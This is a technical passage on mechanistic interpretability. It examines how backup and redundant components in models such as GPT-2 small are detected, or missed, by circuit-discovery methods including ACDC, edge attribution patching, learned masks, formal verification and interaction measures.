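Three backup heads behave like name movers and also come late enough to respond to a loss in layer 9. Two of them, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero, and the third, 10.10, had the smallest slope of the seven heads that passed. The law is therefore most convincing for a head that suppresses names and least convincing for the heads that look most like backups. But the result for 10.1 and 10.6 depends on the method. All ten heads had reliable slopes with the reference values that Ahmad and colleagues used in the larger models.

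The responses may be weak because the dose changes how strongly the core favours one name over the other, but does not change what the core writes in both cases. At a dose of 0, the name movers are halfway between copying "Mary" and copying "John", and their output may still contain a signal that they have copied a name. A backup head that responds to the loss of that signal would then change little. This would fit the finding by McDougall and colleagues that most backup heads respond to something other than the direction for "Mary", but nobody has shown that such a signal exists.

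### Whether a backup is still a preempted cause

In the backup network, A preempts B. B would have turned Y on, but A's activity keeps B at 0. If compensation actually comes from a component that was already lowering the output before the ablation, preemption looks like the wrong description, because that component was not an inactive backup.

However, a component with a negative slope doesn't necessarily oppose the output. The third name mover, head 10.0, also had a negative slope (−0.055), but it promotes "Mary" in the normal run. A component that responds in a straight line can still be a backup. In the toy network, the backup B = ReLU(1 − A) rises in a straight line as A falls from 1 to 0.

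A variation on that network separates the possibilities. Let Y = A + B and B = $c$ − 0.6A, where $c$ is a constant and A is normally 1. For any $c$, B's slope with respect to A is negative, and ablating A lowers Y by 0.4. A's direct effect is 1, so the self-repair is 0.6.

| $c$ | B normally | Y normally | Y without A | Y without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
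| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we want to explain why Y is above 0. With $c$ = 0.6, Y stays above 0 if we remove A, but falls to 0 if we also freeze B at its normal value of 0. Halpern's modified definition therefore makes A a cause and B a preempted backup, as in the original network. With $c$ = 0, A passes the ordinary but-for test because Y would not be above 0 without it. B works against the outcome, so there is no preemption. With $c$ = 1, either A or B alone is enough to keep Y above 0, so the two are a joint cause, like the duplicates.

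We can tell these three cases apart by B's normal contribution but not by its slope. The units that Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights include examples of all three. Neuron 8773 in the Mistral model opposes the verdict in the normal run. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of the same model has an "own" value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Its normal contribution is therefore almost exactly 0 and rises as the core's signal weakens, so on average it behaves like a preempted backup. A direction in one of the model's attention heads contributes about 0.22 normally and about 0.30 at a dose of 0, so it was already helping in the normal run.

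"Backup" can therefore still refer to a preempted cause, but only if researchers show that the component contributes nothing until another one fails. Many components that earlier studies found by ablation would not meet this condition. The negative heads reduce support for the answer in the normal run. The eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small already contribute as a group in the normal run, so they are closer to joint contributors whose share grows after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

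Components that oppose the answer in the normal run, such as neuron 8773 and the negative heads, are easier to place in a mechanism than idle backups are, because they are already active and removing their opposition favours the right answer. A search that keeps only the components whose removal hurts performance will still miss them, as McDougall and colleagues warn about negative heads in general.

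## How circuit-discovery algorithms handle alternative and joint pathways

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small by searching again after knocking out the heads already known. An automated search applies one rule to every connection in the model. Whether it finds a backup, or both members of a redundant pair, depends on that rule and on what counts as a good circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

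Wang and colleagues set three requirements for a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, $C \setminus K$ the circuit without the components in the set $K$, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference after ablating everything outside $C$.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of components in $C$.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ in $C$, there is some $K$ without $v$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

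A complete circuit must still behave like the full model when a researcher disables the same components in both. In a minimal circuit, every component must affect the circuit's behavior in at least one case where other components have been disabled.

In the duplicates network, with Y in place of the logit difference, a circuit that keeps only A is perfectly faithful because the model and the circuit both give Y = 1. It is also minimal, because removing A brings Y to 0. But if $K$ contains A, the circuit gives 0 while the model, which still has B, gives 1, so the incompleteness score is 1, the worst possible. A circuit with both A and B passes all three tests, including minimality, because removing A changes Y by 1 once B is in $K$.

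The formulas give the same results for the backup network, so a complete circuit there must include B. This is a little odd, because Wang and colleagues describe a complete circuit as one that contains all the nodes the model uses for the task, and the model uses B only in the damaged runs that the formula also covers.

Checking every $K$ is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead tested random sets, whole groups such as the name movers, and sets that a greedy search built to maximize the score. Their full circuit did well on the random sets and the groups, while a smaller circuit without backups or negative heads did not. But the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, or 87% of the normal logit difference, and sets with similar scores for the smaller one. The full circuit is therefore incomplete by their own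 standard, and they could not interpret most of the sets that showed this.

Many later studies use a check that takes less compute. They remove the circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. In the duplicates network, removing A leaves Y at 1, so one experiment shows that a circuit containing only A is incomplete. But in the conjunctive network, removing A alone turns Y off, so a circuit containing only A counts as complete even though it can't produce Y. The original definition rules this out because $K$ can be empty, in which case completeness requires faithfulness.

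### Greedy edge removal

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that treats the model as a graph in which an edge carries one component's output to a later component's input.

1. Start with the full graph and order the components from the output back to the input.
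2. Take the edges into each component one at a time, and replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
4. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.

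The edges that are still clean at the end form the circuit.

Suppose ACDC runs on the duplicates network, with the fall in Y as the measure and a threshold of 0.1. It tests B's edge first. Y stays at 1, so the edge remains corrupted. It then tests A's edge. Both inputs to the gate are now off and Y falls to 0, so ACDC keeps A's edge. In the opposite order, it would keep B's. Chen and colleagues got this result when they ran ACDC on their one-layer transformer with an "or" gate. Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting, and found that it changed their results on one task, continuing repeated sequences.

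In the backup network, the order in which ACDC tests edges makes no difference. ACDC corrupts only the edge from A to Y, so B still reads the normal value of A and stays at 0. Y falls to 0, and ACDC keeps A and drops B. If a search ablated whole components instead, starting with A, B would turn on and Y would stay at 1. The search would then discard A and keep B, the idle backup, as the entire circuit. Testing edges avoids this error because it measures direct effects, but it never finds B.

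ACDC did well on a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It selected 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had previously found by hand. It was worse at finding components that work against the correct answer. When it measured performance by logit difference, it missed the negative name movers, because removing them increases that difference and so looks like an improvement. When it used KL divergence instead, it found them only at very small thresholds.

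Conmy and colleagues considered a rule that would keep the circuit's logit difference close to the full model's, but found it unstable. In one run of an early version of the algorithm, which maximised the logit difference instead, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with about 3.55 for the full model. Under a matching rule, an edge that raises the logit difference brings the circuit closer to the model only when the circuit's value is too low, so the algorithm could keep or drop the same edge depending on when it tested it.

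The choice of measure also changed which algorithm looked best. Conmy and colleagues scored each algorithm by ROC-AUC, which is roughly the chance that the algorithm ranks an edge from the published circuit above one from outside it (guessing would score 0.5). On the Mary-and-John task, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. A gradient-based method scored 0.789 and 0.836 with the same two measures. This scoring treats the published circuit as correct, but Conmy and colleagues doubt that it is, and the incompleteness scores give good reason for doubt.

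### Gradient scores

ACDC tests every edge separately. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, applies the gradient estimate from attribution patching to all edges at once and keeps the edges with the highest scores. It computes each score with every other edge at its clean value.

EAP can therefore drop both duplicates, which each score 0 because the gate is saturated. ACDC kept one because it left the first edge corrupted while testing the second. The circuit that EAP finds is both incomplete and unfaithful, since Y is 0 when both duplicates are missing.

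Taking the gradient at the corrupted run instead reverses the problem. EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over points between the two runs. The table gives the scores of the edges from A and B, in that order.

| Network | Gradient at the clean run | Gradient at the corrupted run | Average (EAP-IG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Backup | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
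| Conjunctive | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Additive | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

EAP-IG gives both duplicates a positive score, but the score shrinks as the number of copies grows. With ten duplicates, the gate saturates a tenth of the way from the corrupted run to the clean one, so each edge scores 0.1 and a threshold could remove all ten. The idle backup scores 0 in every column because each score is the gradient times the change in value, and the backup's value is the same in both runs.

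### Learned masks

A third family of methods gives each edge (or component) a mask value $z$ between 0 and 1 and blends its two activations:

$$z \cdot \text{clean} + (1 - z) \cdot \text{corrupted}$$

Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the masked model's output close to the original model's, with a penalty $\lambda$ on the number of edges kept. Subnetwork Probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted for circuits, and the later EdgePruning both work this way.

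Suppose the penalty on the duplicates network is $\lambda(z_A + z_B)$. Y is 1 whenever the masks add up to at least 1, so training lowers their sum to 1, and all splits of that sum are equally good. Real methods push each mask towards 0 or 1, so one duplicate ends up in the circuit. When Chen and colleagues ran EdgePruning on their toy transformer, the starting values of the masks determined which one.

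A fairly high penalty can remove a conjunctive pair but keep additive parts that contribute no more in total. Keeping both parts of the pair preserves an output of 1 for a penalty of $2\lambda$, while keeping one additive part preserves an output of 1 for a penalty of only $\lambda$.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe any circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate, each with several senders that feed one receiver. AND gates correspond to the conjunctive network, OR gates to the duplicates, and ADDER gates to the additive network. Their scheme includes no separate gate for a backup that turns on only after a failure.

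As in the toy networks, noising finds every edge of an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and denoising finds every edge of an OR gate, which needs only one. Both find every edge of an ADDER gate. A greedy search also finds part of the gate its direction is poorly suited to. For example, in a denoising search of an AND gate, restoring A changes nothing, so the search marks A as irrelevant and leaves it at its clean value. Restoring B then turns the output on, so the search keeps B. ACDC does the same in the noising direction when it keeps only one of two duplicates.

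Chen and colleagues work out the smallest set of edges that would satisfy each requirement. They use the definition of completeness that takes less compute to check, under which removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour.

| Gate | Edges needed for faithfulness | Edges needed for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Any one |
| OR | Any one | All |
| ADDER | All | All |

One example network has an AND gate with two senders, an OR gate with two senders, and an ADDER that combines the two results, making six edges in total. The smallest faithful circuit omits one of the OR gate's input edges, and the smallest complete circuit omits one of the AND gate's, so each has five edges. Only the circuit with all six edges shows how the network works. A method that optimises faithfulness and also rewards small circuits therefore favours dropping redundant edges, and a better optimiser won't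 bring them back.

To fix this, they run the search in both directions and compare the results. They classify edges found only by noising as AND edges, edges found only by denoising as OR edges, and edges found by both as ADDER edges. With EAP scores, this method correctly sorts the duplicates, conjunctive and additive networks.

With ACDC, the same rule would make mistakes even on the toy networks. Greedy noising keeps one duplicate and denoising keeps both, so one edge of the OR gate is in both circuits and the rule labels it ADDER. The backup network is a problem for either method. A's edge appears in both circuits, so the rule treats A as additive, and B appears in neither. The combined search thus finds simultaneous redundancy but misses a backup that is idle in both runs.

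### Gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning. They used the Mary-and-John task, the years task, and a task in which the model continues "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" instead of "herself". They compared circuits with the same number of edges, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges.

To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured the change in KL divergence, repeating this 30 times per receiver. With AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, and with ADDER gates, removing a second edge added a lot of damage. These results support the labels, but the small effect of removing one OR edge was guaranteed, because an edge is labeled OR only if noising it has no large effect. The comparison between removing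 one and two edges is more independent evidence.

Removing the combined circuit from the model hurt performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was largest for EAP, as expected from the toy example, because EAP with noising misses both inputs to an OR gate.

The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. On the Mary-and-John task, with 5,000 edges, two noising circuits from EdgePruning differed by about 510 more edges than two combined circuits did. The excess was 127 edges for ACDC and 14.5 for EAP. Low variation isn't necessarily a good sign, because EAP can give the same answer every time by consistently leaving out both duplicates.

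For ACDC and EdgePruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show their circuits are better, and they call their contribution largely theoretical. But a comparison of faithfulness was unlikely to show an advantage, because a circuit can be faithful with only one edge per OR gate.

The gates that ACDC recovered on the Mary-and-John task fit the known roles of the heads fairly well. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. For example, the name movers needed input from both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate, which agrees with the finding that each adds directly to the logit of "Mary".

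How common each gate is depends on the method:

- ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges.
- EAP found far fewer OR edges.
- EdgePruning found few AND or OR edges and many more ADDER edges.

Chen and colleagues attribute the EdgePruning result to how the method values individual edges. If an AND gate with two edges contributes 0.8 to the output, each edge is credited with only 0.4, so an ADDER edge that contributes 0.5 seems a better use of the edge budget. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output in all the methods. These proportions change so much with the algorithm that none of them can be taken as a fact about GPT-2 small.

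If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it will include ADDER edges that the denoising search cut off, and the rule will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment. They compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found misalignment acceptable when the sizes were about equal, so they match the sizes throughout.

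If this fix made the two sets exactly the same size, the number of edges found only in one would equal the number found only in the other, so the counts of AND and OR edges would be equal in any model. Chen and colleagues match the sizes only approximately, but this choice may partly explain why the counts are nearly equal under ACDC.

### What gradient dropping recovers

AtP\*, the improved form of attribution patching from Kramár and colleagues, includes a gradient-dropping step to catch components whose direct and indirect effects cancel. For a model with $L$ layers, the score of component $n$ is the average over prompts of

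$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left| \hat{I}_\ell(n) \right|$$

where $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ is the estimate with the gradient through layer $\ell$ blocked. This takes one extra backward pass per layer.

Suppose A and B from the backup network are in different layers of a 12-layer model, and the gradient reflects both A's direct effect of 1 and B's response of −1. The ordinary estimate for A is 0. Blocking B's layer removes the response and gives 1, while blocking any other layer gives 0. A's score is therefore 1/11, or about 0.09. This distinguishes A from components with no effect, but A would be easy to overlook in a list of components with effects near 1, and its score would be smaller in a deeper model.

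This cancellation occurs in trained models. Kramár and colleagues highlighted three MLP neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects ordinary attribution patching had badly underestimated, and gradient dropping corrected the estimates. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

Gradient dropping recovers A but not B. B has the same value in the clean and corrupted runs, so its estimate is 0 whichever layer is blocked. Gradient dropping doesn't help with duplicates either, because both copies stay on and the gate stays saturated.

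Gong and colleagues measured how well such scores find the eight backup name movers among the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers. The ROC-AUC was 0.603 for single ablation, 0.581 for EAP-IG, 0.650 for plain attribution patching and 0.665 for attribution patching with gradient dropping. All four are better than guessing, probably because many of the backup heads are slightly active in the normal run. Gradient dropping improves very little on plain attribution patching. A method that measures each head again after removing the name movers reached 0.941.

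Gong and colleagues also prove that no score computed only from a component's normal activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A dormant backup matters only after another component fails. Their proof uses an example in which a backup and an irrelevant component have identical values for all three measures.

Kramár and colleagues also have a test that might help. They set aside the highest-scoring components, then patch random subsets of the rest to estimate how large any missed effects could be. If both duplicates are among the rest, a random half will contain both about a quarter of the time, and patching that half will turn Y off. The test would then show that something was missed, but not which components were responsible.

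### How benchmarks score a missing backup

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on a standard set of models and tasks, and found that gradient-based scores and learned masks located circuits best. The benchmark measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Both of its circuit metrics derive from faithfulness (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026).

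A method that finds one duplicate and misses the other does not lower its faithfulness score, and can even raise it. Let Y = (A or B) + D, with all three parts on, so that Y is normally 2. Suppose two methods rank the parts differently, and we measure each circuit's faithfulness as the share of Y it preserves.

| Ranking | One part | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D, B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
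| A, B, D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The ranking that leaves the duplicate until last has the larger area. A method that scored A and B as equally important would do worse, because it would put the second duplicate in second place, where it adds nothing to the circuit's faithfulness. Missing both duplicates does lower the score. If A and B are tied at 0 with hundreds of irrelevant edges, the curve stays at 0.5 until one of them happens to enter the circuit.

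In the 2025 competition built on the benchmark, combining several methods worked well, and so did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Combining methods might recover both of two redundant components if different methods pick different ones. Filtering could remove redundant components, since they can matter on only a few prompts or appear in only half the runs.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

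All of these methods judge a circuit on a sample of prompts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural-network verification software to prove claims about every input in a continuous region. They offer guarantees of input robustness, patching robustness and minimality. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a chosen tolerance of the model's for every input in the region. It is patching-robust if this holds for every value that the components outside the circuit could take on inputs from a region.

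None of the three is completeness, and on the duplicates network, whether a circuit meets the first two depends on the region. If the signal is on throughout the region, the circuit with only A passes, because Y is 1 whatever value B takes. If the region also includes inputs with the signal off, that circuit fails, because a verifier could take B's value from an input where the signal is on and insert it into a run where the signal is off, wrongly turning Y on. Patching robustness would then require the circuit to include B. The regions in the experiments were small neighbourhoods around particular images, so they would seldom include such a change. An idle backup is left out of the circuit even when the region is wide, because its value is 0 on every normal input.

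Minimality here also means something different from what Wang and colleagues meant. Hadad and colleagues define four grades:

- Quasi-minimal: removing at least one particular component breaks faithfulness.
- Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it.
- Subset-minimal: removing any set of components breaks it.
- Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit has fewer components.

The circuit with both duplicates fails all four newer definitions of minimality, because either duplicate can be removed without loss. The same circuit is minimal under Wang and colleagues' definition. Proving that a circuit is minimal in the newer sense therefore also proves that it leaves out exact duplicates.

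The grades also show how greedy search can fail when components cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which the output is the exclusive-or of three parts, one equal to $x_2$ and two equal to $x_1$. Removing any one part changes the output, so a greedy search keeps all three. Removing both copies of $x_1$ changes nothing, because they cancel each other.

Greedy search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of robustness makes faithfulness monotonic, provided the patching region contains the input region and any combination of reachable partial activations is itself reachable. Ordinary faithfulness scores are not guaranteed to be monotonic. For example, adding a negative head to a circuit can lower its logit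 difference.

The search for the smallest circuit uses blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. In the conjunctive network, A and B are each a blocking set, while in the duplicates network the only blocking set is A and B together. If faithfulness is monotonic, a smallest circuit is a smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. It therefore contains both A and B in the conjunctive network but only one of them in the duplicates network. The final circuit doesn't show the redundancy, but the list of blocking sets does, so the list may be more useful for studying backups.

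On the image dataset CIFAR-10, a search that proved input robustness took about 50 minutes on average, compared with 0.23 seconds for one that only sampled inputs. The circuits were similar in size, with about 19 components in the proven ones and 16 in the sampled ones. All the proven circuits held up across the whole neighbourhood of inputs, but only 46.5% of the sampled ones did, and only 9.5% on TaxiNet, another image dataset. Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision models, and they acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Their search for blocking sets stopped at groups of three, so it would have missed a function with four or more interchangeable components.

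## Measuring components together

A search for blocking sets records only whether removing a group of components breaks a circuit. Measuring how far the output falls is more informative, because an experimenter can compare the drop from ablating two components together with the drops from ablating each one alone. The interaction effect is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops.

### Splitting a joint effect

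Let $L(A)$ be the loss from ablating A, and $L(A,B)$ the loss from ablating both parts. The interaction is

$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

| Network | $L(A)$ | $L(B)$ | $L(A,B)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Conjunctive | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The interaction is also the amount by which the loss from ablating B changes once A has been ablated. Ablating one duplicate has no effect on Y while the other works, but lowers Y by 1 when the other is missing. In the conjunctive network, ablating B lowers Y by 1 while A works, but has no effect once A has been ablated, because Y is already 0. The backup network has the same losses as the duplicates, so it has the same interaction.

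Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a positive interaction between two MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the task of completing a year, as in "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". They measured the average logit of the endings that are late enough minus the average logit of those that are too early. Ablating layer 1 lowered this difference by 0.374, ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The combined effect is 0.216 larger than the sum of the separate effects, so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. Layer 0 had a negative interaction with each of the next three layers, as expected if they depend on its output.

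For a larger set $T$, the interaction is whatever the smaller sets inside it leave unexplained:

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, L(R)$$

The loss from ablating a set is then the sum of the interactions of all its subsets, where the interaction of a single part is the loss from ablating it alone. With three duplicates, every single and pairwise term is 0 and the three-way term is +1. With three parts that are all needed, each single term is 1, each pairwise term is −1, and the three-way term is again +1, so the total loss is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The sign of a set's interaction therefore distinguishes duplicates from jointly needed parts in pairs, but not in triples.

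A network with $n$ parts has $n$ single ablations, $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and $2^n - 1$ possible ablations in total. Twelve parts give 66 pairs and 4,095 ablations in total, and the 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit give 325 pairs and about 67 million ablations. Measuring only the pairs is feasible, but it cannot detect three copies of the same part.

Some papers call a negative interaction "redundancy", the reverse of what the duplicates network would suggest. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) zero-ablated every pair of six attention heads in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in colliders. For one pair, which the paper calls strongly redundant, the separate losses totaled 2.244 but the joint loss was 0.732. Ablating at least one of the two heads by itself must have caused a loss of 1.122 or more, so ablating the other head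 as well undid part of the damage. One head seems to do harm when the other is missing, which is not how duplicates behave.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same label for AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model in which ablating attention heads and selected MLP units together did 1.806 less damage than the sum of the losses from ablating them separately. The paper describes this as a single unreplicated measurement. The label makes sense if it means that the second ablation adds little damage, but not if it means that either component could perform the function alone.

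*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by giving each pair two numbers, one for redundancy and one for synergy (the paper's term for joint action). Among ten heads from the Mary-and-John circuit, synergy was highest between induction heads and S-inhibition heads, at 0.383 with almost no redundancy. Redundancy was highest between duplicate-token heads and induction heads, at 0.226 with no synergy. This fits what those heads do, since duplicate-token and induction heads both locate the first "John", while S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output. Three of the ten heads, including the name mover 9.9, had little effect when patched alone but contributed in pairs.

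### Shapley values

Some researchers prefer one score per component to a list of interactions. A standard choice is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here, a component's Shapley value is the amount its ablation adds to the loss when components are ablated one after another, averaged over all possible orders.

In the duplicates network, whichever part goes first costs nothing and the other costs 1, so each part averages 1/2. In the conjunctive network, whichever part goes first costs 1 and the other costs nothing, so each part again averages 1/2. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) explains the Shapley value as the result of splitting every interaction equally among its members. In the notation above:

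$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

A duplicate gets 0 from its single loss plus half of the +1 interaction, for a total of 1/2. A conjunctive part gets 1 from its single loss plus half of the −1 interaction, which is also 1/2. The additive parts get 1 each. Both parts of the backup network get 1/2, although B is idle in the normal run.

Shapley values always add up to the joint loss, and a component that never changes the output gets 0. Single losses don't always add up to the joint loss. They total 0 in the duplicates network and 2 in the conjunctive one, while the joint loss is 1 in both. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that scores from leaving out one item at a time cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Among the toy networks, single losses equal Shapley values only in the additive one.

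A Shapley value therefore reveals a redundant part that single ablation misses, but a score of 1/2 doesn't show whether the part is a duplicate, a backup or half of a conjunctive pair. Calculating the exact value also requires the loss for every subset, and a researcher who has all those losses could report the interactions directly without discarding any information. Shapley values are more useful when there are too many subsets to test, because averaging over a random sample of orders still gives a usable estimate.

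### One component against the rest of the network

Noising and denoising disagree when a component interacts with the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising result the pure effect, and write INT for the interaction that noising adds to it:

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{pure effect} + \text{INT}$$

Each duplicate has a noising effect of 0 and a pure effect of 1, so its INT is −1. Part A of the backup network also has an INT of −1. A conjunctive part has an INT of +1, and an additive part has an INT of 0. The idle backup B has an INT of 0 because neither experiment affects it.

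Vaidyanathan and colleagues write xINT for the interaction between components, which is $I(A,B)$ above. Redundancy makes xINT positive but INT negative because the two subtract in opposite orders. INT is a component's effect when everything else is clean minus its effect when everything else is corrupted. xINT is a component's effect when its partner is ablated minus its effect when the partner is intact.

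An interaction can arise at any component of a transformer, because the residual stream carries other information around the component and later layers combine that information with the component's output. INT is zero if the later computation only adds the two. INT was zero for every component and input in 99 of 129 programs that the Tracr tool compiled into transformer weights. A discovery method that does well on compiled models may therefore be untested on interactions.

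The interactions are large in GPT-2 small. The table shows results for seven heads from the Mary-and-John circuit, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. The corrupted prompt in each pair used three unrelated names. Ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Group | Pure effect | INT | Noising effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
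| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect in the model, but the interaction cancels almost 90% of it. Head 9.6 is also one of the three main name movers, yet noising it improves the logit difference, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that the head hurts performance.

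Noising also lowers the ranks of the four backup heads that behave like name movers, from between 4 and 12 to between 15 and 128. But a researcher who kept the top 26 heads, the size of the published circuit, would still include three of the four. The fourth, head 9.0, would drop out, and so would head 9.6.

Ranking by pure effect leaves out different heads. Noising puts all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising puts only head 5.5 there. These heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and their output matters only if the heads that use it are also working. If the corrupted prompt just swaps the two names, the two rankings nearly agree, but then noising also leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. The averages also hide variation between prompts, which exceeded the average size of the pure effect for 22 of the 26 heads in the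 circuit.

Interactions can make a larger ablation do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with outputs from the corrupted prompts, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The other 118 heads help the model choose "Mary" when the circuit is intact but push it towards "John" when the circuit is ablated. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raises it by 1.08 in the second. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52. Adding this to the separate losses of 4.75 and 1.44 gives the joint loss, apart from rounding. Part of the push towards "John" could be spoofing, since the 118 heads then receive a mixture of two prompts about different people. Replacing every head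 removes most of the conflict between the prompts.

A positive interaction can mean that one component makes up for another's absence, or that a harmful component has become less harmful. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine earlier heads had a negative interaction, as expected when later steps depend on earlier ones. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover had a positive interaction, but these heads are not redundant. Negative name movers lower the logit of "Mary", and they lower it less when the S-inhibition heads are missing. Ablating head 10.7, a negative name mover, normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 once S-inhibition head 8.6 is gone. The single effects distinguish the two cases, because a harmful component's single effect is negative.

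### Conditional co-ablation

The name movers and their backups interact strongly as groups. When Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name movers, the logit difference fell by 0.28. It fell by 0.30 when they ablated the eight backups, and by 1.30 when they ablated all eleven heads. The separate losses add up to 0.58, so the interaction between the groups is +0.72, which is larger than that sum.

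That experiment started from a list of backups. Conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, is a method for finding them when a researcher knows only the main components, which Gong and colleagues call the primary set $S$. For each remaining component $u$, it compares two effects:

1. Ablate $u$ in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate $S$, then ablate $u$ as well, and measure how much the second ablation changes the output.
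3. Subtract the first effect from the second, and rank the components by the result.

If $S$ contains only A, part B scores +1 in the duplicates and backup networks, −1 in the conjunctive network and 0 in the additive one. A component with no connection to Y also scores 0. The method therefore finds both kinds of redundant part but doesn't distinguish a duplicate from a backup.

Gong and colleagues measure each effect over the whole vocabulary, not just on "Mary" and "John". They compute the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. This doesn't require labels for the correct answers. It also ignores direction, so a component that becomes more harmful after the ablation can score as highly as one that becomes more helpful.

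The change in a component's effect combines all its interactions with the primary set. With three name movers in $S$, these are three pairwise terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term. A single comparison measures their sum, whereas measuring only the pairwise terms would take about twice as many runs (567 instead of 283). But the terms can cancel, so a component with a low score may still interact with the primary set.

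#### Why single-component scores miss a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues base their proof that intact-model scores can miss a dormant backup on a short example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is working and 0 when it has been removed, let $b$ be the backup's activation, and let the output be

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

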